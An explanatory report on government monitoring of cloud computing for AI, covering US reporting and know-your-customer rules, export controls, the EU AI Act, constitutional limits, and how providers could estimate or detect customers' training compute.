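# Government Monitoring of Cloud Computing for AI: Constitutional Limits and the Risk of Abuse

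## Computing power, cloud providers and the constitutional questions

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through rules on who gets computing power, how much, and for what. Several schemes rely on compute providers, which are companies that rent out computing power over a network, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller AI clouds. A scheme may require providers to check who their customers are, keep records of what they rent, tell the government about very large jobs, or watch for forbidden uses. The aim is to let a government see who is developing powerful AI. The government would also learn a good deal from these records about the people and companies doing the work, which in the United States makes the constitutional limits on searches, compelled speech and the taking of property relevant.

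### What compute is and why AI needs so much

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is given in FLOP per second, and the size of a training job in total FLOP.

Large models need so much compute because of how they are trained. A language model consists of numerical settings called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, the model predicts text one token (roughly a word fragment) at a time, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next predictions. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token. Training a model with 300 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (3 ×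 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers accept the expense because more compute produces better models. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes scaling laws in many areas of AI, under which performance on the training task improves predictably as compute increases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

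The standard argument for regulating AI through computing power, or compute, comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone who has them can copy, but chips are physical objects. This makes compute *detectable*, since a large training job fills a data center and draws a lot of electricity. It is *excludable* because whoever holds the chips can refuse to let someone use them, and *quantifiable* because a regulator can count chips, hours and operations. Few firms make the chips or rent them out. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of the world's AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle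 together owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

These properties have limits. A dangerous model may be small enough that a rule aimed at giant training jobs would miss it. Such a rule would miss AlphaFold 2, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can but took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Better algorithms also lower the compute needed for any given ability. Individual chips are hard to trace, too. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip released in 2022) into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Chips are much easier to track in the data center of a large company that bills for them by the hour, which is a large part of why compute governance focuses on providers.

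### A start-up rents 10,000 chips

Take an American start-up that wants to train a language model. At the H100's release price of $34,000, buying 10,000 of them would cost $340 million before the building and the power supply. So it rents 10,000 H100s from a compute provider for 90 days, which comes to 21.6 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and real training jobs might achieve 40 percent of that. The total is then

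10,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP,

enough for the model with 300 billion weights. One chip working alone would need almost 2,500 years.

The length of the rental is realistic. Training runs have been getting longer, and Epoch AI sees economic reasons for them to stop lengthening at around nine months. The job is large but well below frontier scale. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, treats a cluster of 100,000 chips, costing three to five billion dollars and drawing 130 to 180 megawatts, as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. The start-up has a tenth as many chips, and less than one percent of the capacity of the largest known AI data center. Its job would still cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the European Union's AI Act adds duties, but not the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US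 executive order, since revoked.

### Four roles for the provider

The start-up's whole project runs on another company's machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this dependence to make cloud providers intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, much as banks are under the rules against money laundering. Airlines are another precedent, since they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

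The proposal gives the provider four roles. As a *securer*, it protects the start-up's model, code and data from theft by locking buildings, patching hardware and guarding networks. Large providers already do this well enough to stop opportunistic thieves, though probably not the hacking groups of a hostile state. As a *record keeper*, it stores high-level information about who rented what, so that investigators could trace a harmful model back to its maker. As a *verifier*, it checks, for example, that the start-up is who it claims to be, or that a job declared as several small training runs is not one big one. As an *enforcer*, it acts on the results of these checks by slowing or refusing a job, or closing the customer's account.

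Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate matter. In many cases, they argue, the provider should keep its records private and release them only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant. For a very large training run, a regulator might instead require the provider to report automatically. Much of the constitutional argument depends on that choice, because automatic reporting would give the government information about a customer without the judge's approval that a warrant requires.

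The arrangement assumes that the cloud provider and its customer are different companies. But Google trains models in its own data centers, and a company that does this has a strong incentive to be lenient when monitoring itself. For such cases, the proposal relies instead on whistleblower schemes, special regulation or direct inspection.

### Three tiers of data

The information a provider could record varies greatly in sensitivity. Heim and colleagues sort it into five technical categories, which fall into three tiers for legal purposes.

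| Tier | What it includes | In the start-up's case | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity data | Name, address, payment details, email and IP addresses | The company's name, its bank account, the addresses its engineers log in from | Yes, though customers can fake much of it |
| Usage data | Chip type, number, hours, network traffic and power | 10,000 H100s for 90 days, with the traffic between them | Mostly, for billing and maintenance; customers can hardly alter the billing figures |
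| Content | Training data, code, model weights, prompts and outputs | The 17 trillion tokens, the training program, the finished model | It sits on the provider's machines, but providers typically cannot inspect it, by design |

The distinction between usage data and content is imperfect. Fine-grained readings from individual chips count as usage data, but Heim and colleagues caution that analyzing some of them could expose details of the customer's data. Content is the hardest tier to justify collecting. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers automated monitoring of selected cloud customers for signs of misuse, but doubts that this would be legally and commercially viable at the required scale, even with technical privacy protections.

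### Visibility and surveillance

Supporters of provider duties point out that governments can currently see little of frontier AI development. Most of it happens inside private companies, and officials often depend on what those companies report. After recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, with the ability to investigate, a duty that would fall mainly on developers. A provider's records would give regulators a second source of information. If the start-up told a regulator that it had trained nothing larger than a toy model, an invoice for 21.6 million chip-hours would cast doubt on that claim, although the invoice alone could not show whether the chips had trained one large model or hundreds of small ones.

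Some supporters of monitoring want regulators to see much more than invoices. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large providers log all access and usage, tie the logs to verified identities, report suspicious activity, and deny unverified users compute above a threshold. Regulators would inspect the logs.

A log that lets a safety regulator trace a customer will be just as useful to other officials. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who favor compute governance, warn that intrusive versions of it could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that every additional body holding the data raises the chance of a leak. AI adds to the concern. The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, observes that bulk metadata used to be of limited use because a human analyst had to go through it record by record, whereas AI systems can now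 combine millions of data points. Its examples are location data, browsing histories and communication records, which are far more personal than a count of chip-hours, though the login times and IP addresses in a provider's files are closer to that kind of data.

Supporters mainly reply that the scheme would affect very few people, since only a handful of firms run jobs of frontier size. Heim and colleagues also point out that data-protection law guards individuals' personal data more strictly than facts about companies. This is a good answer as long as the scheme stays narrow, but Heim and colleagues concede that some of the measures proposed at the time may have been too broad. Even a fixed threshold could cover more customers over time as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, and at that pace the start-up's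 job would cost about a seventh as much in five years.

In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would collect and protect the data needed to verify how private companies use their chips, and whether exposing it to the government would violate privacy or proprietary rights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these tensions as structural and says engineering alone cannot resolve them, which leaves much of the work to law.

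### Three amendments and whom they bind

The main limits in American law come from three amendments in the Bill of Rights (National Archives, *The Bill of Rights*).

The Fourth Amendment protects people and their "houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures, and it allows warrants only on probable cause. As the U.S. Courts' *What Does the Fourth Amendment Mean?* explains, judges decide whether a search is reasonable by weighing the intrusion against legitimate government interests such as public safety.

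The First Amendment bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Courts read it to cover some cases in which the government forces a person to speak, so it can apply to a law that requires a company to write reports.

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves in criminal cases. It also bars the government from taking away life, liberty or property without due process of law, which generally means notice and a fair hearing, and requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use.

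All three bind governments. The First Amendment names only Congress, but state and local officials must obey it too. The Freedom Forum's *'Congress Shall Make No Law'* traces this to the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, which extended much of the Bill of Rights to them. *State Action Doctrine* gives the general rule that the Constitution applies to public bodies and officials and not to private people or organizations, except for its ban on slavery. So if the provider decides for its own reasons to study the start-up's usage, or to drop it as a customer, the start-up may have a claim under its contract or a statute, but not under the Constitution.

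A legal duty changes the position because the law imposing it is an act of government. Suppose Congress orders the provider to log the start-up's usage and send the figures to an agency every month. The provider can object on its own behalf, since it must open its business records and write reports it would not otherwise write. The strength of that objection depends on what the reports must contain. *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, would allow the reporting of objective figures, such as the length of a training run, but raises constitutional concerns about demands for subjective assessments or invasive disclosures.

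The start-up may have objections too. *"Volunteer" Searches* (2023), a law review article, calls the state-action requirement "ironclad", but a search by a private party meets it when that party acts as "an agent or an instrument of the Government". A provider that looks through its customer's files because a statute requires it to might be such an agent. Another question is whether the start-up kept any right to privacy in facts it gave to a business. The Supreme Court took up that question for phone location histories held by Google in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. The Fifth Amendment matters most if the provider's duty extends to enforcement. If an official ordered the provider to disconnect the start-up on day 60, the start-up could lose two months of paid work and perhaps the model itself, and a court might have to decide what notice and hearing it was owed.

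## What providers have been asked to collect and report

American officials first wanted cloud companies to identify their customers because foreign hacking groups were renting servers in the United States, launching attacks from them, and moving on before investigators could obtain records. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to write regulations to stop this. The Biden administration adopted the approach and extended it to AI.

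### Identity checks on foreign customers

The 2021 order concerned "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. An American provider would have to verify the identity of every foreign person who opened an account. It would keep the person's name, national identification number, address, email address, phone number and source of payment, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It would also keep the IP address, date and time of each login. Almost all of this is identity data, though login times also show when a customer's staff were at work.

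The provider would keep these records, and the order asked Commerce to limit other parties' access to them. Under a separate power, Commerce could forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for a whole country, where hackers made heavy use of American servers.

An executive order of this sort instructs an agency, so cloud companies have no duties under it until the agency issues a final regulation. Commerce took three years to produce even a full draft.

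In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied the idea to AI policy in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from finance, where banks must verify clients' identities before and while serving them. Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers do the same for customers whose compute use exceeds a threshold, keep records on them, and report high-risk ones to the government. The threshold would change with the technology so that the scheme continued to cover only frontier developers. The 2021 order had no such threshold, so even a foreign student renting one server for an afternoon would have to prove her identity.

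Egan and Heim were also concerned with export controls. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could still rent one over the internet. They saw rental as easier to regulate than export, because a provider can meter a customer's access and suspend it at any time, while a chip can't be taken back once it has left the country. But customers can switch to a provider in another country, so Egan and Heim wanted the United States to seek matching rules abroad.

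### Developers and clusters under the Biden order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 the same month. It called for reports from AI developers, owners of large computing clusters, and cloud companies with foreign customers.

A developer would report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It would tell the government how it protected the training process, who possessed the finished weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. The owner of a large cluster would report its existence, location and total computing power. The order counted a cluster as large if its machines stood in one data center, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, ten times what the start-up in the running example rents.

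These two duties took effect for a while. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce was using the Defense Production Act to compel such reports from developers and cluster owners. A provider with a large enough cluster therefore had to tell the government about its own building and machines, but the cluster report did not include customers' names. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

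The duty to report on foreign customers required a regulation, which Commerce proposed on January 29, 2024. The draft combined the requirements of both orders and remains the most detailed American attempt to specify what compute providers should report.

### The January 2024 draft on foreign customers

Under the draft, each American provider would run a customer identification program. The provider would ask every prospective customer for enough information to decide whether the customer, or anyone who ultimately owned it, was foreign. Americans would have to answer too, because the provider could not identify its foreign customers otherwise. Only foreign customers would undergo the full identity check, which would collect much the same data as the 2021 order listed. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, and would certify to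 Commerce each year that its program was working. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would need their own programs. Commerce could exempt a provider that ran an approved scheme for deterring abuse.

Identity records would normally have stayed with the provider. Reports on AI training would have gone to Commerce automatically. Suppose the start-up were French. If its job counted as a covered training run, the provider would have 15 days to send Commerce:

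- the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and login addresses;
- an estimate of the operations used in the training run;
- the expected start and end dates;
- information on training practices, including the model of chip;
- information on cybersecurity practices, including how the customer protected the model's weights.

The first item is identity data, the next two are usage data, and the last two are harder to classify. The provider knows which chips it rented out, but it may not know how a customer protects its model weights once they leave the provider's machines, so it would have to ask the customer. The draft did not require the weights themselves, the training data or the code.

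A provider would have to report when it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The draft borrowed its definition of knowledge from export law, where the term also includes awareness of a high probability that something is happening or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts or willful avoidance of them, so a provider could not protect itself by refusing to look at its own invoices. It was less clear how far a provider would have to go in looking for facts it did not already have, and a cautious company might well have watched its customers more closely than Commerce intended.

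The draft's broad definition of a covered model made this worse. Providers would have had to report any foreign customer's transaction that resulted, or could result, in a large AI model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The draft's examples included finding software vulnerabilities, social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) and generating disinformation. Any good language model can write a persuasive email, so as written the definition covered nearly all of them. Commerce planned to narrow it later with technical conditions published in interpretive rules. Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations on a very large cluster, which would have exempted the French start-up at 3 × 10^25, but the draft left that number out of its definition.

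A numerical threshold is workable, if imperfect, because a provider can count chip-hours. But a provider can't tell from chip-hours what a model will be able to do, and while the model is still in training, the customer may not know either. A provider applying a capability test is therefore under pressure to examine the customer's content, while one applying a compute test can rely on usage data alone. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

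### Two proposals from September 2024

Commerce's second draft, published on September 11, 2024, would have made the developer and cluster reports quarterly. Any American company or resident would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that controls sensitive exports, if it planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster above 10^20 operations per second within the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about security measures, possession of the model's weights and the results of safety tests, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Commerce expected no more than about 15 companies to exceed either threshold at first.

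This proposal placed a lighter burden on compute providers than the January draft. A provider would report on its own clusters and models, and customers would report on their own models. The proposal depended on Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked four months later.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, was broader than either draft in that it covered all customers, not just foreign ones. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model (more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million), the operator of the computing cluster would have to collect the customer's identity, payment details, contact information and business purpose. The operator would also have to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and repeat the assessment for each later job of that size. It would have to record the IP addresses and times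 of logins, keep its records for seven years, and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also need to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was training or running.

This is close to the arrangement Heim and colleagues favor, but the bill did not require the attorney general to get a warrant before asking for the records. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of the setting in which people would use them. The state's next AI safety law, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, imposes duties on developers but not on cluster operators.

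### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The American rule now in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is instead an export control, which regulates the chips and, through them, the customer. It took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which is binding immediately and open to public comment afterward. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

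The rule addresses the rental loophole that Egan and Heim described. In 2009 the bureau advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. A data center could therefore rent out chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have needed a license, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau now takes a stricter view of some past arrangements. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about the legal status of those arrangements "significant but contestable".

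Since November, anyone who exports or reexports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The control applies to data centers "wherever located", so it covers a data center in Norway with a large Chinese customer. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the control more narrowly, as covering data centers in the embargoed countries.

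If a data center abroad begins to serve such customers on a significant scale after the sale, its owner or operator must get a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The bureau decides applications case by case.

"Significant" has a numerical definition: more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Twelve million units therefore come to

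12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The start-up's 10,000 chips would be 13 times the limit, and the clusters in the Biden order were about 130 times the limit. TPP measures capacity at a given moment, regardless of how long the customer keeps the chips. A customer just under the limit, with its chips running at 40 percent of their peak, could perform almost 10^25 operations in a year. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau adds up capacity across data centers that share work over a network as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings.

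A data center operator has to know its customers to determine whether it needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires "robust due diligence" from data centers and chip exporters, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This is in substance a know-your-customer (KYC) duty. The ownership check is demanding because a company in Singapore may belong to a Cayman Islands holding company that belongs to a parent in Shanghai, and the operator has to trace the whole chain. Any customer might have such a parent, so the operator must ask all its large customers about their ownership.

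The rule also requires some usage data, because the operator must count how much capacity each covered customer can access. It comes close to content in one place, where it exempts commercial recommender systems from the license requirement. These systems choose, for example, products in an online shop or posts in a social media feed, and they may run on the same chips that train language models. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to find out what its customer is computing or take the customer's word for it.

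The bureau receives most of this information when someone applies for a license, whereas the training reports in the January 2024 draft would have arrived continuously. An application that doesn't name the customer and the amount of compute is hard to judge. Export regulations also require companies to keep records of their transactions for five years and produce them for inspection.

Another part of the rule does require regular reports. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license because the bureau sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, provided that reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly and says the exempt companies file them, whereas Morrison Foerster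 places the duty on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. Because the reports are a condition of moving hardware, supplying an American cloud company's new site in Malaysia would require them even if the site had no Chinese customers.

The start-up's own job appears to fall outside the rule. The license applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and the bureau's summary refers to "overseas data centers". Chips that an American provider buys and runs in Virginia go through none of those steps. For the same reason, the rule seems not to cover foreign customers who rent chips inside the United States, which is where the January 2024 draft was strongest.

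### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce close that gap by adding remote access to what export law can control. The government could then regulate the use of a chip over a network even if the chip stayed where it was. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after which it still needed a Senate vote. The bill does not itself list any data for providers to collect. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the November rule.

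Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a companion bill followed in the House. As introduced, the Senate bill would require that, before export, advanced chips be equipped with a mechanism for verifying their location. A company with an export license would have to tell Commerce promptly if it had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or showed signs of tampering. Commerce could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and current end user. The register would hold little about what anyone computes, but none of the other American measures includes a standing government record of this kind.

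A more sweeping bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, dates from September 2026 and has not become law. *Reason* magazine's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* describes a ban on superintelligent systems and their listed precursors, along with a pause in advanced development. Officials could hardly enforce a pause without a way to find out who was training what, and compute providers' records would be an obvious place to look.

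### The European alternative

The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold but requires the model's developer, which it calls the "provider", to report, rather than the company supplying the compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations in training a model, or of learning that it will. The start-up, at 3 × 10^25, would have to do so if it offered its model in Europe. Lawmakers reasoned that developers can tell before training ends whether they will cross the threshold, because they allocate their compute in advance.

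The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must document the compute, time and energy used in training and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including the source code, to evaluate it. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

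European officials can obtain more content than any of the American measures would allow, but they have to get it from the company that owns it. That company knows what the regulator has requested and can contest the request in its own name, whereas a customer may never learn that its cloud provider has filed a report. However, the Commission starts from the developer's own count of its training compute and doesn't routinely receive a figure from the data center to check it against.

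| Measure | Identity data | Usage data | Content | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Foreign customers' names, payment and contact details | Login times | None | Provider keeps it | Needs a final regulation to bind providers |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023), developers and clusters | The reporting company | Cluster location and capacity | Safety-test results; who holds the weights | Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
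| Commerce draft, January 2024 | Foreign customers, as in the 2021 order | Operations, dates and chip model of covered training runs | None directly, but the "capabilities" test invites a look | Provider keeps identity records; Commerce gets training reports | Not final when Biden left office |
| Commerce draft, September 2024 | The reporting company | Planned training runs and clusters | Safety-test results; who holds the weights | Commerce | Lost its basis January 2025 |
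| California SB 1047 (2024) | All customers with very large jobs | Login times; whether a job could train a covered model | Stated business purpose only | Attorney general, on request | Vetoed |
| Remote-access rule (2026) | Customers' headquarters, parents and owners | Capacity open to covered customers | Type of workload, if the operator claims the recommender exemption | Commerce, mainly through license applications | In force |
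| Chip Security Act | End user of each exported chip | Location of each chip | None | Commerce | Bill, introduced May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | The developer | Training compute, time and energy | Summary of training data; access to the model on request | European Commission | In force, for developers |

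## What a provider can learn about a customer's computing

Several of these measures depend on how many operations a customer has run, but billing systems record chips and hours. A provider can convert these into a number of operations with a short calculation, without opening the customer's files, but it is harder to work out what the operations were for.

### Estimating operations from an invoice

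The European Commission (2025) sets out the calculation in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, to help developers judge whether they have crossed the AI Act's threshold:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips fall short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or for the results of earlier steps. According to a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, utilization for language models is usually between 20 and 60 percent.

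The guidelines list an H100's peak speed as about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilization, the formula gives 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the start-up's 90-day job, in line with the earlier rough estimate.

The provider knows exactly how many chips a customer rented, which chip model they were and for how many hours, because it bills for them. Most of the uncertainty is about utilization.

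| Utilization | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 100% (not achievable in practice) | 7.7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

Uncertainty about utilization doesn't affect how this job is classified, because the total passes 10^25 FLOP at any utilization above 13 percent and can't reach 10^26 even at 100 percent. A customer with 4,000 chips for the same 90 days would be harder to classify, because the total would be below 10^25 at 20 percent utilization (6 × 10^24 FLOP) and above it at 50 percent (1.5 × 10^25).

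The invoice also doesn't show the number format used in training. The peak speed above is for 16-bit numbers, and chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit ones, according to the Joint Research Centre study. The Commission counts operations in every format equally. If the start-up trained in 8-bit numbers at 40 percent of the higher peak, its total would be 6.2 × 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26, it would need 65 percent utilization, which is a little above the usual range.

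A provider can estimate a customer's computing more accurately by measuring utilization. Heim and colleagues distinguish a "theoretical" estimate, based on the hardware a customer has access to, from an "empirical" one, based on readings from the machines. Counters in AI chips record how many instructions the chips have executed. Power consumption gives a rougher estimate because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

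Developers can also calculate the total by counting six operations per weight per token. The Joint Research Centre study compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission allows developers an error of 30 percent either way. A provider's estimate could therefore reveal that a developer had understated its compute tenfold, but not that it had understated it by a fifth. The study recommends the chip-based method for regulators, partly because developers guard a model's design and the size of its training data more closely than their chip-hours.

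The estimate is an upper limit on the compute the start-up used for training on these machines, since the chips may also have done other work. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that it keeps private, including samples it discards. It need not count safety evaluations or research experiments that only inform its engineers. Both kinds of work appear on the invoice as chip-hours. If the start-up began with the weights of an existing model, the compute that produced those weights counts too, but the provider may have no record of it.

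### Telling training from inference

The main alternative to training on a large AI cluster is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. The customer's order is the provider's simplest clue to which of the two the customer is doing. Heim and colleagues note that a request for tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network makes large-scale training much more likely. Inference doesn't need so many chips in one place.

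Training and inference also leave different physical traces. In each step of training, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), calculate how every weight should change (the backward pass), exchange their results, and update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, since inference needs only the forward pass.

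Training also makes a building's power consumption rise and fall about once a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). All the chips compute together and then exchange data together, and they draw less power during the exchange. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

Network traffic also differs between training and inference. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), training produces many medium-to-large flows of data at once, while inference sends small and medium-size messages that must arrive quickly. Traffic records can also help determine whether the start-up's 10,000 chips trained one large model or hundreds of small ones, which was unclear from its invoice. Chips working on one model have to exchange data with one another, so if the records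 show hundreds of separate groups with no traffic between them, a single large model is unlikely.

These records can reveal more than a regulator needs. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) found that the volume of training traffic depends on the model's architecture, and predicted the traffic for three models with 39 to 145 billion weights. Someone with the traffic records might be able to do the reverse and estimate the size or design of the start-up's model. Usage data alone could therefore expose facts that many developers would treat as trade secrets.

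### How accurate the classifiers are

Of the newest studies, Rahman and Tajdari's is the closest to what a cloud provider could do today. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the data-center B200. Once a second, they recorded nine of the chip's built-in measurements, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, none of which shows the customer's code or data. They then used these readings to build a program that distinguishes AI training from other work. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, catching 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the other work.

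In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified workloads from outside the chip by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the H200 ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

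Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but gave his program no examples of training. The program learned what the customer's declared work (inference and idling) looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recordings that contained undeclared training, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, a provider monitoring 10,000 chips separately would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too little evidence to establish a rate, and a real system would pool readings from many chips, but the example shows why results from a single chip do not carry over directly to a data center.

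Evidence at the scale of a building is weaker. In simulated readings from a facility's power meter, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 percent of openly run training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Their method detects a regular cycle of power use, so another load with a similar cycle can cause a false alarm. Rahman and Tajdari used real machines, but none had more than eight chips. None of these experiments involved a live cluster the size of the start-up's.

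The records operators keep can also be much less detailed than those researchers collect for experiments. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of how to run language models efficiently on a shared cluster, tried to use the cluster's job history to learn what users were doing. The history recorded utilization and whether each job finished properly, but not the model, the number format or the speed. Out of 500,000 jobs, the researchers could identify only 903 as likely uses of vLLM, a common program for serving language models. They could have looked at the scripts users wrote to launch their jobs, but chose not to for privacy reasons.

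A commercial provider probably has more information. Heim and colleagues learned from six interviews with compute providers in 2023 and 2024 that firms often collect readings from clusters and individual machines to improve their services. Keeping every reading would be harder, because nine readings a second from 10,000 chips over 90 days come to about 700 billion for the start-up's job alone. The Joint Research Centre study suggests that regulators accept totals and averages instead, because logs from each chip would be unwieldy at that scale.

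Better classifiers may not help if training and inference grow more alike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as developers improve models through fine-tuning and extra computation during use. AlphaGo Zero, an older DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows the difficulty. According to the Joint Research Centre study, it used about 540 times as much compute to choose each move as it then used to learn from it. The study would count all of this compute as training, though almost none of it went into updating weights.

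### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier that is 98 percent accurate can still produce mostly wrong reports if the jobs it looks for are rare. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs in a year, 100 of them training runs large enough that the law requires a report. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the reportable jobs and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. These figures are invented, but the error rates are close to those in the studies above.

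| | Reportable jobs | Other jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged jobs, or about one in 22, are reportable. If the provider sent the government records on every flagged job, officials would receive records on nearly 2,000 jobs that the law did not cover and would still miss five reportable jobs.

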